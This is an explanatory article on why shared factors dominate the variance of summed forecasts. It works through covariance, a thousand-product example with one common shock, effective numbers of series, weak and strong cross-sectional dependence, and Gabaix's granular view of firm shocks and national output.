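# Why shared factors dominate the variance of summed forecasts

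## Forecast errors and the variance of a sum

Organisations often forecast a total by adding up forecasts of its parts. A retailer adds its product forecasts to get company sales, and a power network adds its district forecasts to get the load on the grid. How wrong the total may be depends on whether the parts' errors tend to go in the same direction at the same time, which can't be seen from any single forecast. Independent errors largely cancel, while an error shared by all the parts grows in proportion to their number. With a thousand products, a shared shock too small to notice in any one of them can cause most of the uncertainty in the total.

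### Errors and their spread

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a shop expects to sell 100 umbrellas next week and sells 114, the error is +14. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines the error as the unpredictable part of an observation and adds that it "does not mean a mistake". *Error measures*, from a textbook on demand forecasting, instead subtracts the demand from the forecast, so a positive error there means the forecast was too high. The choice of sign does not affect squared errors.

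Suppose the shop forecasts 100 umbrellas every week for four weeks and its errors are +14, −2, −14 and +2. The average error is zero, so the forecasts have no bias, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average. Variance measures how large the misses are. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), which brought this arithmetic to investing, defines variance as the average squared deviation of a quantity from its expected value. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the four errors represent four equally likely outcomes, the expected error is zero and the variance is (196 + 4 + 196 + 4) / 4 = 100.

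That is 100 squared umbrellas, a unit nobody can picture, so forecasters usually take the square root. The result is the standard deviation, here 10 umbrellas, and it gives the rough size of an ordinary miss. (Four weeks is of course far too short a record for real use.)

*Variance, Covariance and Correlation*, a handout for an engineering course in probability, gives the rule that adding or subtracting a fixed number doesn't change a variance. So once the shop has settled on its forecast of 100, its forecast error has the same variance as its sales.

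### Two shops

Now the owner opens a second shop across town and forecasts it the same way.

| Week | Error, shop A | Error, shop B | A × B | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14 | +10 | 140 | +24 |
| 2 | −2 | +10 | −20 | +8 |
| 3 | −14 | −10 | 140 | −24 |
| 4 | +2 | −10 | −20 | −8 |

Shop B also has an average error of zero, a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The fourth column gives the product of the two shops' deviations from their expected values in each week, and the average of these products, 60, is the covariance. A positive covariance means that the shops tend to sell more than forecast in the same weeks, and a negative one means that one shop tends to sell more than forecast when the other sells less.

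A covariance of 60 is hard to judge because it depends on the units. If the owner counted umbrellas in dozens, the covariance would shrink by a factor of 144 with no change in the business. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations removes the units and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is 60 / (10 × 10) = 0.6.

The variance of the last column is (576 + 64 + 576 + 64) / 4 = 320. The two shops' own variances add up to only 200, and the remaining 120 is twice the covariance.

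If shop B's errors were instead +2, +14, −2 and −14, it would be as hard to forecast as before, with a standard deviation of 10. But the products of the two shops' errors would be 28, −28, 28 and −28, so the covariance would be zero, and the total's errors of +16, +12, −16 and −12 would have a variance of 200. Someone who looked at the shops one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

### Why expected values add and variances do not

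The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whatever the correlation. The total error in any week is A's error plus B's error, and averaging the sums gives the same result as summing the averages. So a forecaster who only wants the best single number for the total can add the best single numbers for the parts and ignore correlation. Bias adds in the same way. If two shops each sell an average of 3 fewer umbrellas than forecast, their total falls short by an average of 6.

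Correlation affects the spread of a sum, and *Properties of Expectations/Variances of Sums of RVs*, a chapter of econometrics lecture notes, uses a pair of dice to explain why. (RVs are random variables, quantities whose values depend on chance.) When the dice are positively correlated, two very high or two very low rolls together become more likely, so the sum lands far from its mean more often. Two independent dice sum to 2 or 12 once in 18 throws on average. In the extreme case where the second die always copies the first, that happens once in 3 throws. The expected sum is 7 either way, but copying doubles the variance of the sum, from 5.83 to 11.67.

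The general rule takes two lines to derive. Write *a* for the deviation of A from its expected value and *b* for the deviation of B. The deviation of the total is *a* + *b*, and its square is

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*

Now average both sides. The average of *a*² is the variance of A, the average of *b*² is the variance of B, and the average of *ab* is their covariance. Hence

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2Cov(A, B)

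The covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. If two shops each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0, the variance of the total is 100 + 100 = 200, and its standard deviation is 14.1. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 50, so the variance is 300 and the standard deviation is 17.3. At 1, the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20, the sum of the two shops' standard deviations. At lower correlations, the total's standard deviation is less than that sum because some of one shop's error offsets some of the other's.

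### Many series

With N series the derivation is the same, only longer. Squaring a sum of N deviations produces N² products. N of them multiply a deviation by itself, and averaging turns those into variances. The other N(N − 1) multiply the deviations of two different series and become covariances:

Var(X₁ + … + X_N) = the sum of the N variances + the sum of the N(N − 1) covariances

Every pair occurs twice, once in each order, which explains the 2 in the formula for two series.

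Statisticians arrange all these numbers in a square table, the covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For the two shops of the first table it looks like this:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A** | 100 | 60 |
| **Shop B** | 60 | 100 |

The variance of the total is the sum of all the cells, which is 320. If the total is a weighted sum, each cell is first multiplied by the product of the two weights.

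As series are added, the covariances off the diagonal soon outnumber the variances on it. Ten series have 10 variances and 90 covariances; a hundred have 100 and 9,900. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps data and projections for 197 economies, according to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Its figure for world growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by each economy's share of world output. The variance of the error in that figure therefore depends on 197 variances and 38,612 covariances. Even if each covariance is small, together they can outweigh the variances, because there are 196 covariances for every variance.

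Markowitz argued that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance" because the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated." He was rejecting older advice to investors, which held that spreading money over enough securities makes the actual return almost certain to match the expected one. That would be true if the returns were independent.

### From a standard deviation to an interval

To turn a standard deviation into a range of likely outcomes, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution of the errors. The usual choice is the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve that the mean and standard deviation determine completely. In it, 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. *Choice under uncertainty*, another chapter of the demand forecasting textbook, gives the example of a forecast of 500 units and past errors with a standard deviation of 20.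 The 95% interval then runs from 460.8 to 539.2. If the assumptions hold, about 95 in 100 outcomes will fall inside intervals built this way. *Prediction intervals* lists multipliers of 1.28 for an 80% interval and 2.58 for a 99% interval, which would give this forecast ranges of about 474 to 526 and 448 to 552.

The 95% interval for each umbrella shop is 100 ± 20, whatever the correlation between their forecast errors. The 95% interval for the total is 200 ± 28 at a correlation of 0, 200 ± 34 at 0.5 and 200 ± 39 at 1.

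The formula for the variance of a sum holds for errors of any shape, but the 1.96 multiplier depends on the shape. It applies to a total if the errors of the parts are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution, and it is often a fair approximation in other cases. Without any assumption about shape, a forecaster can use Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of outcomes lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. Guaranteeing 95% coverage this way takes 4.47 standard deviations, which widens the interval around 500 to roughly 411 to 589.

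Real errors depart from the bell curve in predictable ways. Sales cannot drop below zero, so slow-selling products have lopsided errors. The textbook also warns that calculated intervals are often too narrow, in part because they leave out the risk that the forecaster chose the wrong model or that the environment changes. It calls it surprising that the intervals in the M5 competition, a large forecasting contest, covered as many outcomes as they should have.

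The width of the interval matters because people rarely act on the middle of it. The textbook's example is a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels a day, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so each missed sale loses $1.40 of profit, while each leftover bagel wastes 10 cents. The best balance is to bake 618 bagels a day, enough to meet demand on about 93% of days. With a second, identical shop supplied by the same oven, the best total is about 1,167 bagels if the shops' demands are uncorrelated and about 1,236 if they are perfectly correlated. *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979) solves the general problem, deriving the expected cost of serving several locations together from the means, variances and correlations of their demand.

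### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from an outside event that affects every series at once. A wet month raises umbrella sales in both shops, and a recession lowers sales of nearly everything. The growth table in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows that output fell in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, by 2.1% in the United States, 6.0% in the euro area and 4.3% in Japan. A forecast that each economy would repeat its 2019 growth rate would have been too high by 4.7 percentage points for the United States, 7.6 for the euro area and 4.0 for Japan. A forecast that 2021 growth would match 2020 would have been too low for all three, by even more.

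Other shared errors come from an input that many forecasts use. If a retailer builds 3% market growth into every product forecast and the market does not grow, its forecasts will be about 3% too high across the whole range. The IMF updates its country projections using what it calls "consistent global assumptions", including the price of oil. In October 2025 the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) used an average of $65.84 a barrel for 2026; six months later the assumption was $82.22, about 25% higher. Projections that assumed different oil prices could not be added up coherently, but a wrong shared assumption affects every country. Higher oil prices hurt importers and help exporters, so part of this error can cancel in a world total.

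An outside event and a shared assumption can also be hard to separate. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* described the war in the Middle East as affecting commodity markets, inflation expectations and financial conditions. Its main forecast assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. If it lasted longer, the projections would miss together.

The remaining source is a flawed model applied to many series. Suppose a company forecasts all its products with a method that reacts two months late to changes in demand. The forecasts will all be too low when the market turns up and too high when it turns down. Over a full cycle, each product's average error may be close to zero, so a bias check on any one product would miss the flaw, which shows up in the covariances between the products' errors.

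A company can see from past errors that its forecasts for two series go wrong together without knowing why. The cause matters because the company can replace a bad model or test its totals against several growth rates, but it can only allow for the weather.

Forecasters can share errors even when they work separately. In the data behind *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022), a paper on merging the forecasts of several experts, forecasters of economic growth tend to be too high together or too low together. The paper therefore splits each error into parts, and the same split works for shops or countries:

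error = bias + loading × f + e

Here f is the common factor, an unobserved quantity that moves many series at once, such as the state of the economy. The loading is how far a series moves when f moves by one unit. The specific error e is the part unique to that series. If f were known in advance, only the specific errors would be left, and their variances would add.

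## A worked example: a thousand products and one shared shock

The importance of a common factor depends on whether one is forecasting a single series or the total. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2022), in *Hierarchies Everywhere*, show this with a retailer whose 1,000 products share a single demand shock. The shock accounts for 1% of the variance of any one product and 91% of the variance of total sales. They took the example from West and Harrison's textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1997).

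Their paper is about forecasting many series together with their totals. They accept that forecasting each series separately is rightly popular and has an excellent record when only the accuracy of the individual forecasts matters. But a manager learns much less from it about the risk that the forecasts will all be "wrong at the same time".

### The set-up

Demand for product i is

yᵢ = xᵢ + f + eᵢ,  for i = 1, 2, …, 1,000

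Here xᵢ is the product's mean demand, which the forecaster knows. The common factor f is the same for all 1,000 products and has mean 0 and variance 1. The specific error eᵢ differs from product to product and has mean 0 and variance 99. The specific errors are uncorrelated with each other and with f. The best forecast of yᵢ is xᵢ, which leaves an error of f + eᵢ. This is the equation at the end of the previous section with no bias and a loading of 1 for every product.

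The paper gives f and the specific errors normal distributions, but the variances below don't depend on that.

The paper doesn't specify the size of xᵢ, so suppose it is 50 units a week for every product. In a week when f is +1, customers want one more unit of each product, 2% above forecast. The specific errors are far bigger, with a standard deviation of √99, or 9.95, so a product can easily sell 10 units more or fewer than forecast for reasons unrelated to the other products.

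### One product, then two

Since f and eᵢ are uncorrelated, their variances add:

Var(yᵢ) = Var(f) + Var(eᵢ) = 1 + 99 = 100

The standard deviation is 10 units. If the forecaster learns the value of f in advance, the new forecast is xᵢ + f, the remaining error is eᵢ, and the variance falls by 1%, from 100 to 99. The standard deviation falls only from 10 to 9.95, so a manager responsible for this one product would have little reason to pay for that information.

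For two different products i and j, the covariance is the average of the product of their errors:

(f + eᵢ)(f + eⱼ) = f² + f·eⱼ + f·eᵢ + eᵢ·eⱼ

The average of f² is the variance of f, which is 1. The other three terms average to zero because f and the specific errors are uncorrelated. So the covariance is 1, and the correlation is 1 / (10 × 10) = 0.01.

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect by comparing two products' sales records. When two series are unrelated, the correlation measured over n weeks typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With two years of weekly data, that is about 0.1, or ten times the correlation we are looking for. Distinguishing 0.01 from zero at the usual 95% level would take about 38,000 weeks, or more than 700 years.

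### The total

Adding up all 1,000 products gives

T = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀) + 1,000 × f + (e₁ + … + e₁₀₀₀)

The forecast of the total is the sum of the xᵢ, or 50,000 units if each xᵢ is 50. The rest of the total is the forecast error, whose two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

Multiplying a quantity by 1,000 makes every deviation 1,000 times as large and every squared deviation 1,000² times as large. So the variance of 1,000 × f is 1,000² × 1 = 1,000,000. The specific errors are 1,000 separate uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 99 each, so the variance of their sum is 1,000 × 99 = 99,000. Hence

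Var(T) = 1,000² × Var(f) + 1,000 × Var(eᵢ) = 1,000,000 + 99,000 = 1,099,000

If the forecaster knows f, the variance of the total falls from 1,099,000 to 99,000, a 91% reduction. The standard deviation of the total falls by 70%, from 1,048 units to 315. Knowing f reduces the standard deviation for a single product by only half a percent.

The covariance matrix gives the same answer. It has 1,000 diagonal cells of 100 and 999,000 off-diagonal cells of 1, which sum to 100,000 + 999,000 = 1,099,000. A forecaster who treats the products as independent keeps only the diagonal and gets 100,000, which is too small by a factor of about 11. Any interval or safety stock based on that figure will also be too small.

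The derivation printed in the paper contains two slips, though its numbers are right. It gives the variance of the total as

Var(1000 × Var(f) + 1000 × Var(eᵢ)) = 10⁶ + 99,000

The right-hand side is correct, but the left-hand side is the variance of an expression made up of variances. Variances are fixed numbers, so taken literally it equals zero. Deleting the outer "Var" doesn't fix it, because 1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 99 is 100,000, the answer for independent products. The outer variance should contain f itself, so that its multiplier of 1,000 gets squared.

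The other slip is in the assumptions, where the paper states that the specific errors are uncorrelated, "so that" the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ is zero. But the xᵢ are known constants, and constants have zero covariance with anything. The derivation needs the covariance of eᵢ and eⱼ to be zero. The statement would also be wrong for demand, because the covariance of yᵢ and yⱼ is 1, which produces the whole result.

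### Why the shared part grows faster

With N products in place of 1,000, the formula becomes

Var(T) = N² × Var(f) + N × Var(eᵢ)

The common factor adds the same value to the sum N times, so its contributions don't cancel. If f is +1, it raises the total for 1,000 products 1,000 units above forecast, and if f is −1, it lowers the total by the same amount. The standard deviation of its contribution is proportional to N, and the variance to N².

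In any week, roughly half of the N specific errors are positive and half are negative, so they partly cancel when summed. Their covariances are zero, so their sum has a variance of 99N and a standard deviation that grows only with the square root of N. For 1,000 products, the standard deviation is 315 units, about 97% less than the 9,950 units it would be if the specific errors all moved in step.

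The factor's share of the variance is N² / (N² + 99N), which simplifies to N / (N + 99).

| Products | Variance from f | Variance from specific errors | Share from f | Standard deviation of the total | The same, per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 990 | 9% | 33 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 9,801 | 9,801 | 50% | 140 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99,000 | 91% | 1,048 | 1.05 |
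| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 990,000 | 99% | 10,049 | 1.005 |

The shock has the same variance in every row. It accounts for half the variance of the sum at 99 products because each product's specific error has 99 times the variance of f.

The last column is the standard deviation of the average error per product. It drops quickly at first, then levels off just above 1, the standard deviation of f. Going from 1,000 products to 10,000 lowers it by only 4%. If the forecaster knew f, the same increase would cut it by more than two thirds, from 0.31 to 0.10.

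### The comparison with market risk

Hollyman and colleagues compare the result to a portfolio of shares, where diversification removes the risk specific to each company and leaves market risk "broadly untouched". Suppose the returns on 1,000 shares follow the same equation as the products, with f as the movement of the whole market, and an investor puts an equal amount into each. The portfolio's return is the average of the 1,000 returns, and its variance is 1 + 99/1,000 = 1.099, compared with 100 for a single share. Diversification has removed nearly all of the specific risk and none of the market risk, which now makes up 91% of the portfolio's variance, the same proportion as in the retailer's total.

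The investor divides a fixed sum of money, so adding shares lowers the risk until only market risk remains. But a retailer who adds products sells more in total, so the uncertainty in total units keeps rising, and only the uncertainty per product levels off.

The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of share prices from the 1960s, relies on this effect. If investors can get rid of specific risk by holding many shares, they have no reason to demand extra return for bearing it. A share's expected return should then depend on how strongly it moves with the market.

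Adding a 1,001st product of the same kind to the retailer's range raises the variance of the total by 2,100. The new product's own variance contributes 100. The other 2,000 comes from its covariance of 1 with each of the 1,000 existing products, counted twice. So a correlation of 0.01 accounts for about 95% of the variance that the new product adds to the total.

Hollyman and colleagues add that the same basic result holds when several factors affect the series, which they think is highly likely in a large collection, and that the correlations between the factors then matter too. Suppose f is the sum of two factors, the weather and the state of the economy, each with a variance of 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, f still has a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.5, their covariance is 0.25 and the variance of f rises to 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. A single product's variance rises only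 from 100 to 100.5, but the total's rises by 45%, from 1,099,000 to 1,599,000. Hollyman and colleagues think considerations like these explain why portfolio managers rely so heavily on risk models with several factors, and they build their own forecasting model along the same lines.

### Where the example comes from

Hollyman and colleagues credit the example to the second edition of West and Harrison's book (1997) "and references therein", which suggests that the example, or at least the idea behind it, is older. They don't identify the earlier work.

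Section 16.3 is the most likely place in the book for the thousand-product example. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) cites that section for its ideas on "bottom-up/top-down" forecasting and for simple theoretical examples of adjusting a forecast to information from outside the model. West also co-wrote the book. A bottom-up forecast adds up forecasts of the parts, while a top-down forecast starts from the total and divides it among them. The thousand-product example would fit either description, since the forecaster in it learns f from outside and revises the forecasts.

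The book first came out in 1989, and its final chapter, *Multivariate Modelling and Forecasting*, already covered forecasting several series together. According to the chapter's abstract, the theory for one series extends easily to several only if the forecaster knows the covariance matrix of the errors. The thousand-product example gives the variances, 1 and 99, but a real retailer would have to estimate them.

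Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024) complain in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* that recent research on forecasting series and their totals has tended to neglect West and Harrison's approach.

### The same pattern in pasta sales

Berry and West encountered a version of the problem in real data on daily pasta sales at one American supermarket. Sales of every item rise and fall over the week with the number of customers in the store. Random variation largely hides this weekly pattern in the sales of a slow-selling item, but the pattern is clear in total sales. Berry and West therefore estimated it from the store's total spaghetti sales and used it in separate forecasting models for 17 spaghetti items. For comparison, they also estimated the pattern separately for each item from that item's own sales.

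Berry and West reported results for four of the items, ranging from one that sold about ten packs a day to one that sold nothing on nine days out of ten. Using the total lowered the squared error by 3% to 6%, averaged over forecasts from 1 to 14 days ahead. These gains are modest and come from one store and a hundred days of forecasts. For each item and horizon, they showed only the best of four settings of each method, which may make both methods look more accurate than they are.

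Unlike f, a weekly pattern repeats, so a retailer who has measured it can use it in next week's forecasts. But it is hard to see in a single item, as f is in the thousand-product example, where the correlation between f and the forecast error is 0.1 for one product and 0.95 for the total.

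## When the shared part dominates and when it does not

In the thousand-product example, all the products are the same size, and one common factor moves them all in the same direction by the same amount. Few real collections of series are so uniform. Some differences hardly matter, but others stop the common factor from dominating the variance of the total. The factor can account for 1% of the variance of every product and still add nothing to the variance of the total, if it raises some products and lowers others so that the effects cancel. If one product is much larger than the rest, its specific error can matter more than the common factor.

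### Equal correlations

Suppose N series all have the same error variance, s², and every pair has the same correlation, r. The covariance of any pair is then rs². The covariance matrix has N cells of s² on the diagonal and N(N − 1) cells of rs² off it, so

Var(total) = Ns² + N(N − 1)rs² = Ns²[1 + (N − 1)r]

If the series were independent, the variance of the total would be Ns². The square bracket is therefore the variance ratio, the variance of the total divided by the sum of the single variances. For the thousand products, s² is 100 and r is 0.01, so the variance ratio is 10.99 and the variance of the total is 1,099,000, as before.

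The same formula shows how many independent series the collection is worth. The average of the N series has a variance of s²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N, and the average of M independent series has a variance of s²/M. The two are equal when

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

M is the effective number of series, which is 91 for the thousand products. As N grows, M approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.01, M stays below 100 however many products there are.

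| Correlation | 10 series | 100 series | 1,000 series | 10,000 series | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whether a correlation is small enough to ignore depends on N × r. A correlation of 0.001 barely matters for 10 series, but it doubles the variance of the total for 1,000.

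If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still holds exactly with r as the average correlation, as long as the variances are equal. A few strongly correlated pairs can therefore affect the total as much as many weakly correlated ones. The average can be negative, for example when products compete for a fixed number of customers. But it can't go below −1/(N − 1), because the variance of the total would then be negative. For 1,000 series, the limit is about −0.001, and at that point the errors cancel completely.

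### Unequal loadings and weights

Now let each series have its own loading bᵢ and its own weight wᵢ in the total. With Σ meaning "add up over all series", the error of the total is

Σwᵢ(bᵢf + eᵢ) = (Σwᵢbᵢ)f + Σwᵢeᵢ

As long as the specific errors are uncorrelated with f and with each other, its variance is

Var(total) = (Σwᵢbᵢ)² Var(f) + Σwᵢ² Var(eᵢ)

The variance that comes from f is proportional to the square of the summed weighted loadings, so positive and negative loadings can offset each other. The variance that comes from the specific errors is a sum of terms with squared weights, so nothing can cancel, and multiplying a series's weight by ten multiplies its contribution by a hundred.

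Each additional factor that is uncorrelated with the others adds another term of the first kind, with its own loadings. If two factors are correlated, the variance also includes twice their covariance times the product of their weighted sums of loadings.

### Loadings that cancel

Suppose f is rainfall. Half of the thousand products, such as umbrellas, have a loading of +1, and the other half, such as sun cream, have a loading of −1. The loadings sum to zero, so f drops out of the total. The variance of the total is 99,000, slightly less than the 100,000 it would be if the products were independent.

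Each product still gets 1% of its variance from f. The correlations between products are still 0.01 in size, but about half of them are now negative. A manager responsible only for the 500 rainy-day products is still exposed to f. The total for those products has a variance of 500² + 500 × 99 = 299,500, and f supplies 83% of it.

The cancellation depends on a fairly even balance of positive and negative loadings. With 550 positive and 450 negative, the loadings sum to 100 and f contributes 100² = 10,000, or 9% of the variance. At about 657 to 343, it contributes half. Balance matters more as the number of products grows. If the split stays at 55 to 45, f contributes half of the variance once there are 9,900 products.

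If a coin toss decided the sign of each loading, the sum of the loadings would usually be around 30 above or below zero. Its square would average 1,000, so f would add no more variance to the total than 1,000 independent shocks of the same size. A factor therefore dominates a large total only if its loadings tend to have the same sign.

### Many factors that each reach a few products

Now suppose there are 50 independent factors instead of one. Each has a variance of 1 and moves its own group of 20 products, all with a loading of +1. One factor might be a supplier's delivery problems and another the popularity of a television chef.

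Each factor adds 20² = 400 to the variance of the total, for a combined 20,000. The specific errors add 99,000, as before. The factors now account for 17% of the variance, compared with 91% in the original example, and the effective number of series is 840. A factor still accounts for 1% of each product's variance, but each product is now correlated with only 19 others.

The factors' share of the variance stays at 17% however many groups of 20 products the retailer adds. If it instead enlarges the 50 existing groups to 200 products each, the share rises to 67%. The effect of adding series therefore depends on whether they respond to new factors or existing ones.

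The factors also have to be close to independent. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.1, products in different groups would have a correlation of just 0.001, but the factors would add 118,000 to the variance of the total and account for 54% of it. Small correlations between groups add up in the same way as small correlations between products.

### Weak and strong dependence

Econometricians distinguish between these cases by what happens to an average as series are added. The usual definition comes from Chudik, Pesaran and Tosetti's 2009 working paper, *Weak and Strong Cross Section Dependence and Estimation of Large Panels* (journal version 2011). It covers only averages that spread their weight evenly enough, a requirement known in finance as the granularity condition. Chudik and Pesaran (2013) note in their survey, *Large Panel Data Models with Cross-Sectional Dependence*,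 that under this condition no weight exceeds K/N, where N is the number of series and K is a constant that does not change as N grows. If K is 5, for example, no product out of 1,000 may have a weight above 0.5%, and none out of 10,000 may have a weight above 0.05%.

Dependence is weak if the variance of every such average goes to zero as N grows, and strong if the variance of at least one stays above some positive number.

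In the original example, the variance of the plain average is 1 + 99/N, which never falls below 1, so dependence is strong. If the products instead come in groups of 20 and the number of groups grows, the variance of the plain average is 119/N. This goes to zero, as does the variance of every other evenly spread average, so dependence is weak.

Dependence is strong in the rainfall example, even though the variance of the plain average, 99/N, also goes to zero. The definition covers every evenly spread average, including one that gives each rainy-day product a weight of 2/N and the rest zero. That average has a variance of 1 + 198/N, which never falls below 1. Strong dependence means that some broad total is exposed to the common factor, but a forecaster still has to check the loadings to find out whether the total of interest is exposed.

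Chudik and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the loadings, dependence is strong if and only if there is at least one strong factor, meaning one whose loadings, ignoring their signs, have a sum that grows in proportion to N. They also show that an evenly spread portfolio can get rid of a strong factor entirely only if its weights are chosen to fit the loadings or happen to fit them, as they do for the retailer with equal numbers of rainy-day and sunny-day products.

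The other result is that dependence is strong if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows in proportion to N. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the series can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. In the original example it is N + 99, or 1,099 for a thousand products. With groups of 20, it is 119 for any number of groups.

### Between weak and strong

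Weak dependence doesn't mean that errors cancel as well as independent ones would. Bailey, Kapetanios and Pesaran (2012), in *Exponent of Cross-sectional Dependence*, measure the cases in between. In their model, a factor has a substantial effect on only about N^α of the N series. The exponent α lies between ½ and 1, and the average loading of the affected series is not zero. The variance of the plain average is then roughly

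Var(average) ≈ κ²N^(2α − 2) + c/N

Here κ² is the factor's variance times the square of the average loading among the affected series, and c/N is the contribution of the specific errors. If α is 1, the factor's contribution doesn't shrink as series are added, and dependence is strong. If α is below 1, both contributions go to zero and dependence is weak. But if α is still above ½, the factor's contribution shrinks more slowly than that of the specific errors, so the factor eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining variance.

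The table below applies this to the retailer. The factor has a loading of 1 for the products it affects and 0 for the others, and every specific error has a variance of 99.

| α | Products affected, out of 1,000 | Share of total's variance from f | Products affected, out of 10,000 | Share of total's variance from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 126 | 14% | 631 | 29% |
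| 0.8 | 251 | 39% | 1,585 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 501 | 72% | 3,981 | 94% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 91% | 10,000 | 99% |

At an α of 0.8, dependence is weak by definition, and only about one in six of 10,000 products responds to f. Yet f accounts for 72% of the variance of the total. The average error per product has a standard deviation of 0.19 units, nearly twice the 0.10 a forecaster would calculate by treating the products as independent.

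Bailey and colleagues estimate α from the variance of the average alone, which avoids estimating every cell of a large covariance matrix. After rescaling each series to a variance of 1, their simplest estimate is

α ≈ 1 + ln(variance of the average) / (2 ln N)

For example, if the average of 100 such series has a variance of 0.25, the estimate is 0.85. Chudik and Pesaran report that Bailey and colleagues' estimates range from 0.77 to 0.92 for typical large sets of macroeconomic data, and are around 0.97 for output growth, inflation and share prices compared across countries. These are all well above ½, so a shared factor will tend to dominate broad totals in data like these, even where dependence is not strictly strong.

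But a low estimate doesn't prove that the shared part is harmless. In the thousand-product example, f affects every product, so α is 1. The average of the rescaled products has a variance of 0.011, from which the formula gives an α of only 0.67. Because it sets κ² to 1, although f supplies just 1% of each product's variance, the formula can't distinguish a factor that weakly affects all 1,000 products from one that strongly affects about 100. Bailey and colleagues derive this bias and show that it shrinks only as the logarithm of N grows, so the estimate would be 0.83 even with a million products.

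### One very large product

Weak and strong dependence are defined for evenly spread averages, but many real totals are far from even. In the original example, with one factor and loadings of +1, if one product sells 200 times as much as each of the other 999, its loading is 200. Its specific error is also 200 times as large as before, so the variance of that error is 200² × 99.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
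|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | (999 + 200)² × 1 | 1,437,601 | 26% |
| Specific errors of the 999 products | 999 × 99 | 98,901 | 2% |
| Specific error of the large product | 200² × 99 | 3,960,000 | 72% |
| Total | | 5,496,502 | 100% |

The large product makes up a sixth of sales, but its specific error supplies 72% of the variance. Learning that error in advance would therefore reduce the variance more than learning f.

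The shared factor f and the large product's own error matter equally when the large product makes up about 10% of sales, because 0.1² × 99 is close to 1, the variance of f. This threshold doesn't depend on how many other products there are. Adding small products reduces the effect of the large product's own error only if it reduces that product's share of sales.

The large product violates the granularity condition if it keeps its sixth of sales as the range grows. Even without a common factor, the thousand products would diversify only as well as 35 independent products of equal size, a number found by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared sales shares.

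The calculation assumes that the large product's error grows in proportion to its sales, but errors often grow more slowly than that. If the 200-fold product behaved like 200 independent small ones, its specific error would have a variance of only 200 × 99 = 19,800, and f would account for 92% of the variance of the total. In an intermediate case, where the standard deviation of the specific error as a percentage of sales falls with the sixth root of size, the large product's specific error would account for 31% and f for 65%. The share due to f therefore depends heavily on how quickly percentage errors shrink with size, which a forecaster can estimate from past errors.

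### Large firms and national output

Economists disagree about whether shared shocks dominate the fluctuations of whole economies. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) argues that shocks to separate firms don't cancel out, because a few firms are so large. Many economists hold that the shocks to millions of firms must cancel, and so attribute booms and recessions to shocks that affect the entire economy.

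If firms have independent shocks and the same volatility, the standard deviation of output growth is

σ(output) = σ(firm) × h

where h is the square root of the sum of the squared ratios of each firm's output to national output. With a million equal firms, h is 0.1%. At a firm volatility of 12% a year, output growth would have a standard deviation of 0.012%, whereas actual fluctuations are around 1%.

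But firm sizes in the United States approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the largest firm is about twice as large as the second, three times as large as the third, and so on. In Gabaix's simulations of a million such firms, the median h is 12%, which gives a volatility of 1.4%. Under Zipf's law, volatility falls in proportion to 1/ln N instead of 1/√N. Going from a thousand firms to a million therefore halves volatility, whereas with equal firms it would fall by 97%.

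For the actual American economy, Gabaix uses sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP) and gets an h of 5.3% for 2008. This implies a productivity volatility of 0.63%. He multiplies it by 2.6 to allow for the response of labour and capital, which gives a GDP volatility of 1.7%.

A giant firm can be as volatile as a smaller one because some shocks affect the whole company. In Gabaix's example, if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are exposed to those shocks too, so its percentage variance doesn't halve. In the terms used here, a firm's specific error is a common factor for its own stores.

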